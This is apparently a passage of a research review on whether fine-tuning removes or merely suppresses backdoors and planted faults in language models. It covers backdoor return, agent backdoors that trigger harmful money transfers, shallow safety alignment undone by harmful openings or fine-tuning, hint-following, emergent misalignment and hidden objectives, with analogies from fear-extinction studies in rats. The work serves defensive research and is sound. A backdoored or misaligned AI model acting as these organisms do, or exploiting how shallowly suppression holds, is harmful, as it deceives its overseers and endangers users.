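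SebastianP, one of the replication's authors, guesses that reinforcement learning and other methods that train a model on its own answers would be much worse than supervised training at suppressing backdoors. In a separate attempt to teach a model pirate speech with DPO, loosening the penalty for moving away from the original model worked best. The model then talked like a pirate some of the time, but also sometimes produced long strings of meaningless symbols.

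### Backdoors that return during the same training

The researchers saved copies of the 70-billion-weight models at six stages of backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each copy on normal answers. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early and then came back as this training on normal answers continued, which they call backdoor return.

The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so the instability of fast training can't be the only cause. It returned much less often with pirate answers than with normal ones. The researchers don't know why it returns and haven't found a way to predict or prevent it.

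This makes time to suppression a less reliable measure. Suppose a backdoor disappears at step 50, returns at step 200 and disappears again at step 800. An experimenter who stops at step 100 would record fast suppression, while one who waits for a lasting result would record slow suppression. The early disappearance may be a temporary disruption of the outputs, like the collapse and recovery of old facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

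In the same sweep, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to suppress, even though the model's behavior on triggered prompts was already perfect at the earlier stages. Two models can therefore show a behavior equally often before suppression but differ in how hard it is to suppress.

### A small model that resisted

The 8-billion-weight model without distillation was the most resistant, even though its backdoor training was the shortest, at 778 steps, compared with 2,780 for the distilled model of the same size. Training a LoRA adapter on either normal or pirate answers did not suppress the backdoor at a learning rate of 0.001, which is unusually high even for LoRA.

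The researchers then updated every weight instead of training an adapter. At a learning rate of 0.00003, this worked better but still not well enough. At 0.00005, training on normal answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers reduced the backdoor to about 50%. The model's score on a set of math problems fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered too much.

Replacing a random half of the model's answers with nonsense would halve the backdoor rate, but it would also halve the math score. If the actual loss in math was not much more than 20%, pirate training did better than this baseline, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in the backdoor rate. Still, a higher learning rate only partly suppressed the backdoor, and it considerably reduced math performance.

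In follow-up work on 15 backdoors, the same researchers found that backdoors installed by training every weight were much more durable than those installed with a LoRA adapter, though larger adapters narrowed the gap. In the models where every weight was trained, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before math ability fell by 10%.

They also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the questions and answers of a broad knowledge test, then pirate-trained it, updating all its weights. The model forgot very little of what it had memorized. At a slightly higher learning rate of 0.00005, it forgot more but kept most of it. Recently learned material can therefore survive training at rates that affect some backdoors, though memorized answers may be easier to keep than complex behavior.

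The learning rate can also change how much model size appears to matter. In tests of two backdoors on Qwen 2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, larger models seemed slightly more resistant to backdoor removal when both the installation and the pirate training used a learning rate of 0.00003. At 0.00005, the difference disappeared. Because both rates changed together, it is unclear which one mattered.

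### When extra steps don't make up for a lower rate

Experiments on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, give better evidence that the learning rate matters apart from the total dose, though they don't use a conventional backdoor. In one setting, each prompt contains an instruction to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise, and the model initially obeys. The researchers then train it only on prompts where the flag is 0, with answers that mention elephants, and test whether it also starts to mention elephants when the flag is 1.

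The behavior to suppress is mentioning cats. No training example contradicts it, because cats were never the right answer on those prompts. This resembles training against a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In other settings, the model should learn to speak Spanish or write informally regardless of what the prompt asks for. In one setting, a smaller Qwen model is trained on examples of cheating on coding problems.

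For the large model, the researchers usually trained a small LoRA adapter with Adam on answers written by GPT-4o-mini, at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. They expected that a rate N times lower would need about N times as many steps, where N ranged from 6 to 30. But when a high rate suppressed the old behavior, the lower rate could fail even after 6 times the expected number of steps, and in some settings after 50 times.

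For example, suppose training at a learning rate of 0.001 succeeds in 100 steps. At 0.0001, one would expect success in about 1,000 steps, but the model might still show the old behavior after 6,000 or even 50,000. The table compares these results with the predictions of three theories, in multiples of the number of steps needed at the high rate.

| How much lower the rate is | Predicted, if only rate × steps matters | Predicted, if noise causes it | Predicted, if drift grows with the cube of the rate | Not enough in some runs | Not enough in the most extreme runs |
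|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 | 36 | 300 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60 | 500 |
| 30 times | 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 180 | 1,500 |

The results contradict the first prediction. Noise could explain the ordinary cases, but less easily the extreme ones. Cubic drift fits better, although Pashakhanloo's calculations concern changes in representations rather than how a trained behavior spreads to new prompts.

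The measurements are also rough. Repeating some runs with the training examples in a different order changed the number of steps to suppression so much that the researchers used error bars of a factor of four. A small excess over a prediction could therefore be due to chance, but chance could not explain a fiftyfold excess.

The researchers also multiply each run's learning rate by its number of steps. For the high-rate runs, they count the steps until the old behavior fell to 50%, and for the low-rate runs, they count all the training steps. The products differ by a factor of 4 to 56. The researchers write in one summary sentence that the high-rate runs have the larger product, but this appears to be a mistake. Many of the low-rate runs never reached 50%, and the researchers add that a fourfold difference in the product means 40 times as many steps when the rates differ tenfold. Both points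 make sense only if the low-rate runs have the larger product.

In another comparison, they gave the low-rate run more steps, so that the learning rate times the number of steps was about the same for both runs. They chose a point in the high-rate run where the score on a broad knowledge test had fallen by less than 10%. In every setting, the high-rate run had suppressed the old behavior substantially more. This comparison comes closer than most experiments to varying speed while holding the dose fixed. But with a tenfold difference in rate, noise would still move the high-rate run's weights about three times as far as the low-rate run's.

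Another possible reason comes from Rofin and colleagues, who found that larger steps change a model's internal features more for the same improvement on the training task. In the elephant setting, the model already mentions elephants on the training prompts, so it has little left to learn from them except the other model's style. Small steps might teach it that style with few side effects, while large steps might also disturb how it processes the flag. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Qwen models.

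These experiments measure how far training spreads to prompts outside the training data, not how easily the suppressed behavior can be brought back. A high learning rate may remove the model's tendency to follow the flag, or it may hide it more effectively, as pirate training hid the backdoors in the Llama models. Telling these possibilities apart would require retraining the fast and slow models, along with a suitable control.

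The researchers did test whether abilities damaged by high learning rates could be recovered. At rates of 0.0005 or more, performance on olympiad problems or instruction-following tests fell in many settings. Training on a small number of good answers, about 40 in one example, often restored most of the lost performance. The researchers suspect that the high rate had suppressed these abilities only shallowly. They appear to have found that this retraining left the newly trained behavior largely in place, though their wording on this point is confusing.

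If so, the unwanted behavior was harder to bring back than the abilities damaged along with it. But the repair data targeted only those abilities, so this is weak evidence of removal. Pirate-trained models also seemed to have lost their backdoors until the researchers trained away the pirate speech. A comparable test here would be to train the model to follow some other flag and then check whether it starts mentioning cats again.

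A fault in a model organism that survives training at a normal learning rate may disappear quickly at a rate ten times higher. The researchers therefore recommend trying such high rates before concluding that a model organism is robust, while checking for damage to its other abilities.

### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Training against a known backdoor can also affect backdoors that the developer doesn't know about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, answered in a positive or negative tone, wrote in capitals or lowercase, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

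The experiments removed each backdoor by training the model on ordinary web text with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The rest of the text was unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Each removal took 20 steps of 1,024 samples, so the model saw the trigger about 200 times. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

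In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Removing the fixed-sentence "BOB" backdoor had almost no effect on the French one. Removing other kinds of backdoors hardly affected the fixed-sentence ones.

Bouger and colleagues then varied the learning rate while removing the French or the positive backdoor from this model. The higher the rate, the more the other backdoors weakened. All other settings stayed fixed, so the higher-rate runs also received a larger dose of training. In a separate test at the usual rate, including the trigger in a larger share of the samples also weakened the other backdoors more. More intensive removal training therefore has a larger effect on other backdoors, but these experiments can't show how much of that effect is due to speed.

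To find out why removing one backdoor sometimes removes others, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations of each network component when the network was given a particular trigger. If d(i, k) is the average change that removal i causes in component k, the distance between removals i and j is the sum over all components of |d(i, k) − d(j, k)|. An untargeted backdoor usually disappeared once the distance between the removal being performed and the backdoor's own removal became small. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate was above 0.9.

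The correlation may overstate the similarity between removals. The distance compares how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals could change activations in opposite directions and still look identical. The data also include the early stages of training, when little has changed and all the backdoors still work, which helps to produce a correlation.

The other backdoors often kept working almost perfectly while the internal change built up, then failed suddenly. A behavior can therefore drop abruptly after a gradual change inside the model, and a graph of the outputs would show only the drop.

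The triggers' shared form may explain part of the effect, because a model could learn to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When the researchers replaced the positive backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis, removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive one. The researchers didn't retrain the models to see whether the weakened backdoors would return, so all of these results measure suppression and can't show whether the weakened backdoors were actually removed.

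### Different outcomes at the same learning rate

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defense on models that use tools, such as email and banking software. The defender doesn't know the attacker's backdoor, so they install a second one with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the first backdoor will disappear too.

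In this study, when a model with the attacker's backdoor detects the trigger, it first writes a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" and then performs a harmful action, such as transferring money. This lets the researchers measure separately whether the model detects the trigger and whether it acts on it.

The second backdoor was installed successfully in 100 of 115 experiments. In 56 of these, installing it erased the first one, as judged by the model's behavior. In 15, the first backdoor persisted, and in 10 it partly survived. In the other 19, the model still recognized the original trigger but no longer carried out the original attack. In 8 of those 19, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. A test that counted only the original attacks would have recorded all 19 as successful removals.

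Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then suppressed most of what remained. When the model learned to continue the user's task without mentioning the trigger, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it learned to announce the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Models trained the second way still recognized the defender's trigger every time but almost never acted on it.

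Installing several backdoors at once made them harder to erase. A later defensive backdoor erased 36% of them, compared with 56% of those installed alone. But when the defender knew one trigger and trained against it directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%.

Huang and colleagues also estimated which output words each layer of one model was promoting after this treatment. The model behaved normally on the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some layers. This is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because similar words appeared in the backdoored model on harmless prompts, and the figure doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor.

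The study used the same learning rate for removal throughout, so it doesn't test the effect of speed, but it does show how much outcomes can vary at a single rate. In one test, the researchers reinstalled five backdoors that had survived a defensive backdoor, this time using training examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well before the defense, but four of the five disappeared after it. A comparison of fast and slow suppression would have to hold such details fixed.

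An experiment on removal speed would also need repeated runs at each learning rate. When Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate for installing backdoors, one model completed 62% of its ordinary tasks at 0.00001, none at 0.00003 and 62% again at 0.0001. They ran each rate only once and suspect that unstable training may have contributed. If an experiment compared only two rates, with one run each, a result like this could easily look like an effect of speed.

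## Safety fine-tuning methods compared by how well suppression lasts

Studies of safety training usually give each method a similar amount of training and compare the results, so they reveal little about speed. They do show that a behavior that has almost disappeared after safety training sometimes stays away, but its low rate at that point doesn't reliably predict whether later training will bring it back.

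### Training that changes the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation for relapse, which is that safety training can be shallow, mainly changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all its effect by making such openings likely.

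When Qi and colleagues started a chat model's answers with the opening tokens of harmful ones, harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half. The model was not retrained, so its ability to give such answers must have survived safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 76.4% in four steps and 87.9% in six, and it changed the first few tokens of the answers most.

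Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning encourage shallow suppression. People rarely write example answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so SFT doesn't teach a model to recover from a harmful start. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can't penalize what would follow one. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* similarly describes safety training as teaching a model a single choice, whether to fulfill or refuse a request.

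Spreading suppression over more training steps may not make it deeper. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that under SFT and DPO, later tokens contribute little to the gradient throughout training. One likely reason is that once an answer begins with "I cannot", even the original model predicts the rest of the refusal well, so there is little error left to correct. Different training data can make suppression deeper. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and the effects of training spread across the whole assessment.

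In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for tokens that the original model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Such tokens are weak evidence of incomplete learning, because probabilities sum to one and any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. Many of the tokens they found were punctuation and formatting. Their remedy, which trains the model further to suppress these tokens after harmful openings, gives more useful evidence. They took models with and without this extra training and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

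| Model | Harmful opening supplied | Same, with extra training | After ordinary fine-tuning | Same, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The extra training improved both results in every model, but it took 20 passes through its data, so the larger amount of training may explain part of the benefit. Across models, shallowness predicted relapse poorly, since Qwen 3 was the most vulnerable to harmful openings but relapsed least after fine-tuning. The initial rate of harmful answers predicted relapse no better. It was at most 1.4% in the other three models, yet ordinary fine-tuning raised it to between 21% and 25%.

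### Starting from answers that have already gone wrong

He and colleagues designed their own method, PEARL, to teach models to recover from a bad start. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning they used against hint-following. GRPO gives each of the model's attempts at a question an advantage of

(r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that group of attempts. If three attempts score +1 and one scores −1, the good ones each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73.

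Equal scores provide no training signal, so GRPO stops correcting a model once it no longer cheats when it answers from the beginning, even if it would still cheat when continuing a partly written cheating answer. PEARL supplies those partial answers. Before suppression begins, the faulty model writes 50 answers to each question, and the researchers save the ones that follow the hint. During training, PEARL cuts saved answers off at random points within their first 256 tokens and has the model continue them. If an answer stops just after the decision to trust the hint, the model can earn the reward only by rejecting the hint.

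For each question, the model makes four attempts from each of three starting points, one fresh and two from saved answers. PEARL compares attempts only with others from the same starting point, and it doesn't train the model to reproduce the saved text. He and colleagues compared this with SFT on interrupted answers, in which a ready-made correction follows the saved text.

### What came back after retraining

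He and colleagues measure hint-following as how often a model switches to a wrong option when a hint points to it, counting only questions the model answers correctly without a hint. The table gives averages over three runs for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights. Before suppression, its hint-following rate was 70.3%.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 500 faulty examples | After 2,000 faulty examples |
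|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| SFT on interrupted answers | 8.4% | n/a | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, gave similar figures from single runs. After harmless retraining, the figure rose from 6.0% to 11.5% for SFT and from 1.7% to 3.8% for PEARL.

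Harmless retraining roughly doubled the rate for every method tested, so in this case a low initial rate predicted a low final one, and PEARL finished lowest mainly because it started lowest. But PEARL's increase amounts to only two or three questions per run, since each run used 200 test questions and the models answered a little over half of them correctly without a hint.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the initial rate did not predict how well suppression lasted. PEARL started lower than SFT, at 1.6% against 3.9%, but SFT held up better after 2,000 faulty examples. Gradient ascent had the lowest rate, 0.6%, but this was a sign of damage, since the model answered fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly.

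It is also unclear how much of the increase after harmless retraining came from the planted fault returning. Before it was trained to follow hints, the original GPT-OSS-20B switched to the planted option 26.1% of the time, well above the SFT model's 11.1%. Harmless retraining may have partly undone the SFT model's new resistance to hints without restoring the planted fault.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) fine-tunes several models trained to ignore misleading cues, along with the original model as a control, for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue-following rose in all of them, including the original. When the original model's increase was subtracted, relapse was indistinguishable from zero for every method tested on Gemma models.

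### A fault without a trigger

The other model organism from He and colleagues has no hint to target. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to someone who was bored. This spread from narrow training to general bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. Another model judged 29.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers misaligned. To suppress this behavior, they used 500 general safety questions, then retrained each model on the insecure code.

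| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT on interrupted answers | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

SFT on interrupted answers initially had half of GRPO's misalignment rate but ended with twice GRPO's. On 48 other questions, it had the lowest initial rate of any method tested, at 1.2% against PEARL's 1.6%, but after 18,000 examples its rate was 12.5% and PEARL's was 2.0%. Training on partly bad answers was therefore not enough to make suppression last; the model also had to practice recovering from them with text it generated itself.

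PEARL generates up to three times as many attempts as GRPO, which could have explained its advantage. He et al. tested this by giving GRPO 24 attempts per question, the same number as PEARL. After 18,000 examples, GRPO's misalignment rate was 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

All four suppressed models were harder to misalign than the original model, which had never had the fault. By that comparison, even SFT would count as removal. The original model isn't the right control, though, because it didn't get the safety training, which may itself make a model resist insecure code while leaving the old mechanism intact.

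Harmless retraining didn't bring the misalignment back, and the SFT model's misalignment rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after the 6,000 reasoning examples. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that training on unrelated text didn't restore a memorized secret either, but one to three steps of training on the secret itself did. A behavior that stays suppressed through ordinary fine-tuning may therefore still be almost entirely intact.

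Suppression may also last longer if it is broader, though nobody has tested this directly. The earlier version of He and colleagues' paper describes a model with two faults, hint-following and the exploitable-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. SFT against hint-following cut it to 0.8% but left the backdoor active 86.0% of the time. GRPO and PEARL, each after a brief round of SFT, lowered that rate to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. This benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, and the backdoor stayed at 87.5% or higher.

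### When harmless training reduces the fault

Other experiments, still in progress in 2026, produced a different ranking of the methods. The researchers planted three hidden objectives in models with 3 to 20 billion weights. The models learned to follow grading code, answer metadata or an authority's opinion instead of working out the answer. SFT reduced this behavior by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning reduced it by 0% to 98%, depending on the model, the objective and the random seed. DPO had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions.

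Reinforcement learning failed because the planted behavior appeared in essentially every answer, so all the attempts at a question got the same reward. PEARL tries to address this problem. The hint-following models in He et al. sometimes resisted the hint, which gave GRPO a contrast to learn from, but it still failed on Qwen3-4B without a round of SFT first.

DPO can fail even while its loss falls, because it rewards a change in the relative probability of two answers. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion, DPO could make it a billion times more likely and the model would still give the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. This weakness may be specific to deeply trained faults. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) argues that DPO has an advantage over SFT in restoring safety, because models trained with SFT tend to copy the surface wording of safe answers.

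Harmless supervised retraining then reduced the planted behavior further, whichever method had come first. Average rates ranged from 47% to 89% before this retraining and from 33% to 36% after it. These final rates were not far above that of a control that never had a hidden objective, which went from about 39% to 29%.

This may explain much of the apparent conflict with He and colleagues. Harmless training could move the hint-following rate toward a level that depends on the model and the data, so the rate falls if it starts above that level and rises if it starts below. Their Qwen3-4B results fit this pattern. After harmless retraining, hint-following rates of 1.6%, 3.9% and 74.8% changed to 4.0%, 4.5% and 5.2%, respectively. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, because PEARL's advantage remained after retraining.

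The retraining data also differed. He and colleagues used math and coding problems, whereas the hidden-objective experiments used more multiple-choice questions, which directly train a model to choose the right option. The hidden-objective experiments also planted and suppressed the behavior with questions from the same set, which probably made it easier for SFT to overwrite the planted answers. He and colleagues used separate sets.

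The hidden-objective researchers conclude that SFT erased the objectives, because the models followed hints no more often afterward than the control did. But that comparison covers only outputs, and the researchers didn't retrain the models on the planted behavior, so some of the mechanism behind it could remain. Their GPT-OSS-20B results are even harder to interpret, because that model followed the hints about 90% of the time before they planted an objective.

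### A penalty is different from a low learning rate

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Like a low learning rate, the penalty restrains change, so it might seem to act like slow suppression. But a low learning rate mainly affects how long training takes to reach its goal, whereas the penalty changes the goal.

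The model that maximizes this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model follows a hint 70% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, and the reward is −1 for following the hint and +1 for answering correctly. The maximizing model's odds of following the hint are then (0.7/0.3) · exp(−2/β). However long training lasts, this model follows the hint 24% of the time if β is 1 and 4% of the time if β is 0.5.

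In this example, the starting model already has the fault, so the penalty helps preserve the fault. A similar penalty can help if developers apply it after suppression. Qi and colleagues limited how much later fine-tuning could change the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and the effects of safety training lasted better.

The penalty also applies to the model's outputs rather than its weights. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, pulling the weights toward their original values preserved old representations. A penalty on outputs might preserve less, because the weights could still change in ways that don't affect the outputs. No known experiment has compared the two methods while suppressing a fault.

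He et al. set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero in their hint-following runs, so the penalty can't explain how GRPO and PEARL performed there. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also sets β to zero, on the grounds that the untrained base model is a poor reference when reinforcement learning follows other fine-tuning.

The hidden-objective researchers suggest that a penalty may have contributed to the failures of reinforcement learning. It probably mattered little in the runs where every attempt earned the same reward, because there was no reward signal for it to oppose. For DPO, which has its own version of the penalty setting β, they varied β a hundredfold and trained for two, five or ten passes through the data. The planted behavior did not decrease in 35 of the 36 combinations, and it fell by 0.6% in the other. DPO's training signal was wrong for the task,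 and neither a weaker penalty nor longer training made up for that.

### Speed in the existing runs

He et al. didn't report time to suppression. To train against hint-following, they ran SFT for about 94 steps from a starting learning rate of 0.00002, and GRPO and PEARL for 60 steps from 0.00005. Summed over all steps, the learning rate was therefore about 1.6 times as large for the two reinforcement learning methods. On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO's suppression still wasn't more durable than SFT's, but the methods differ in too many other ways to show that the learning rate had no effect. The learning rate can't explain PEARL's advantage over GRPO, because both used the same rate and number of steps.

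Retraining on the fault used learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. The ranking of methods stayed largely the same across these rates, except after retraining on 2,000 hint-following examples at the highest rate, when the models relapsed badly whichever method had been used. These results concern how fast a fault returns and don't test whether the speed of the original suppression matters.

The researchers saved a copy of the model every 20 training steps, or every 10 for reinforcement learning against emergent misalignment. If those copies still exist, the researchers could test each one for the fault and estimate when its rate fell below, say, 10%. The estimate would be rough, since a fault that disappeared at step 3 would look the same as one that disappeared at step 19. They could also retrain the copies to see whether training beyond that point made suppression last longer, as Luo and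 colleagues found in their artificial language. But copies from a single run differ in how much training they have had, so this would measure the effect of the amount of training rather than speed. No known study of safety training in large language models has varied only the learning rate during suppression and then compared how much of the behavior returned.

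## Gradual and abrupt change in the training signal: experiments on fear extinction

No experiment described so far compared a gradual data schedule with an abrupt one. Psychologists have made that comparison with fear, mostly in rats. They train an animal to fear a sound by pairing it with shocks, then suppress the fear by either stopping the shocks at once or phasing them out. In most of the rat experiments described here, less fear returned after the gradual schedule. The evidence in people is weaker, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on a neural network.

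### Fear that comes back

In fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone that ends with a brief electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, and researchers measure its fear by how much of the tone it spends motionless. In standard extinction, they keep playing the tone but stop the shocks, and the rat freezes less and less.

Extinction suppresses the fear but often doesn't remove it. The fear can come back after a few weeks without training (spontaneous recovery), after a few shocks without the tone (reinstatement), or when the rat hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place (renewal). None of these events pairs the tone with a shock again, so the rat must have kept some of what it learned in conditioning. Researchers can also restart the pairings and measure how quickly the fear returns. They call this reacquisition, and it corresponds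 to a relearning test on a model.

An older theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, can't explain why fear returns. It treats learning as a change in the strength of a single association between tone and shock, so extinction should undo conditioning. The usual explanation, which *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* repeats, is that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the fear memory instead of replacing it.

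### Making the shocks rarer

In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) proposed that this second memory forms because the change is so surprising. A rat that expects a shock and doesn't get one makes a prediction error. Large, persistent errors might lead it to form a new memory, and smaller ones to revise the old one. If so, phasing out the shocks should weaken the fear memory itself.

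Rats received three pairings of a tone with a shock, then heard the tone 24 times the next day. The standard group got no shocks that day. The gradual group got them on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. The reversed group got them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. These two schedules differ in only one shock, which came on trial 3 for the gradual group and trial 13 for the reversed group. No group got a shock on the last nine trials.

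The first experiment tested spontaneous recovery after 30 days, with 16 rats in the standard group, 16 in the gradual group and 15 in the reversed group. The second tested reinstatement, with 8, 12 and 12 rats in the same respective groups. The day after extinction, these rats got two shocks without the tone, and a day later they heard the tone again. The table shows the average share of the tone's duration that rats spent freezing.

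| Schedule | First experiment: end of extinction | 30 days later | Second experiment: end of extinction | After reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (abrupt) | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reversed | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reminder shocks had the larger effect. They raised freezing by 41 percentage points in the standard group and 33 in the reversed group, but only 6 in the gradual group. Some of this increase may have been fear of the box, since the standard and reversed groups also froze more before the tone began. In the 30-day test, freezing rose by 4 points in the standard group and fell by 8 in the gradual group. The gradual group's higher starting level may account for part of that difference, although the groups did not differ significantly at the end of extinction.

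On the extinction day, rats in the gradual group heard the tone without a shock 19 times, compared with 24 for the standard group, so more extinction training can't explain the gradual group's advantage.

The abrupt schedule had looked better the day after extinction, when the standard group froze less than the gradual and reversed groups. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, report that their original analysis of the first experiment wrongly included a rat with no 30-day data. Without that rat, they found that freezing had risen significantly more in the gradual and reversed groups than in the standard group between the end of extinction and the next day. The main 30-day result did not change, so testing the rats only on the next day would have led to the wrong choice of schedule for lasting suppression.

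### Making the shocks weaker

In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) reduced the strength of the shocks instead of their frequency. They conditioned rats by pairing a tone with a shock of 0.8 milliamperes. Over the next three days, the gradual group heard the tone with shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamperes, while the standard group heard the tone alone. Both groups then heard the tone alone for at least one more day. Most groups in the six experiments had eight rats.

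| Experiment | Spontaneous recovery | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradual against standard | Less fear after gradual | Not tested |
| 2. Gradual against standard | No clear difference | Less fear after gradual |
| 3. Adds a group with the same shocks in scrambled order | No clear difference | Less fear after gradual than in either other group |
| 4. Adds groups that go straight to the weakest shock | Less fear after gradual than in the other groups | No clear difference |
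| 5. Conditioning in a different box from extinction | More fear after gradual | Not tested |
| 6. Three weeks between conditioning and extinction | More fear after gradual | More fear after gradual |

The scrambled group got the same shocks as the gradual group, so weaker shocks alone were not enough. Going straight to the weakest shock did not help either, which makes it unlikely that the gradual group had simply come to remember the shock as mild.

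The size of the first drop may matter. Kennedy and colleagues discuss another team's experiment in which rats conditioned with shocks of 0.5 milliamperes went straight to shocks of 0.1, and less of their fear returned than after standard extinction. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this drop was small enough for the rats to revise the old memory, but that a drop from 0.8 to 0.1 was too large.

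In experiments 2 to 4, the benefit was significant in only one of the two tests, and not always the same one. With eight rats per group, that is weak evidence. Kennedy and colleagues therefore pooled the rats from all six experiments that had gradual extinction (46 rats) or standard extinction (47 rats) under the usual conditions. The gradual group showed less spontaneous recovery, by about 0.9 standard deviations. It had also heard the tone without a shock less often. In the first experiment, for example, it heard 16 such tones before the test, compared with 40 for the standard group.

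In Experiments 5 and 6, rats conditioned in the same box as extinction, or only a day before it, again did better with the gradual schedule, but a change of box or a long delay reversed the effect. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that in those cases the shocks during gradual extinction were stored in a second memory, leaving the rats with two memories that contained shocks. Gradual change seems to help only when the rest of the situation stays the same.

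Neither group of researchers showed that gradual extinction removes the fear memory. Kennedy and colleagues think that the rats stored conditioning and extinction in one memory, where extinction interferes with the recall of conditioning. That would be a more durable form of suppression. Measuring brain activity might show whether the fear memory remained, but both groups measured only freezing.

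A reacquisition test would have been closer to the definition of removal, but neither study ran one. Gershman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rats learned to expect a reward, and those whose rewards gradually became rarer relearned more slowly afterward. However, that study's researchers proposed another explanation, which Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) describe in *The effect of gradual extinction training*. They proposed that rats that had experienced a mixture of rewarded and unrewarded trials no longer took one reward as a sign that more would follow, so they relearned slowly even if the old association was intact. A similar problem arose with Luo and colleagues' language model, whose relearning slowed even though a probe could still read the deleted rules.

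### Weaker results in people

In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (2015), Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues tested 31 students in virtual reality, 15 with standard extinction and 16 with gradual extinction. The students learned that a virtual spider usually came with a blast of air to the neck and that a virtual scorpion never did. The next day, they received two air blasts and then saw the animals again in a different virtual room.

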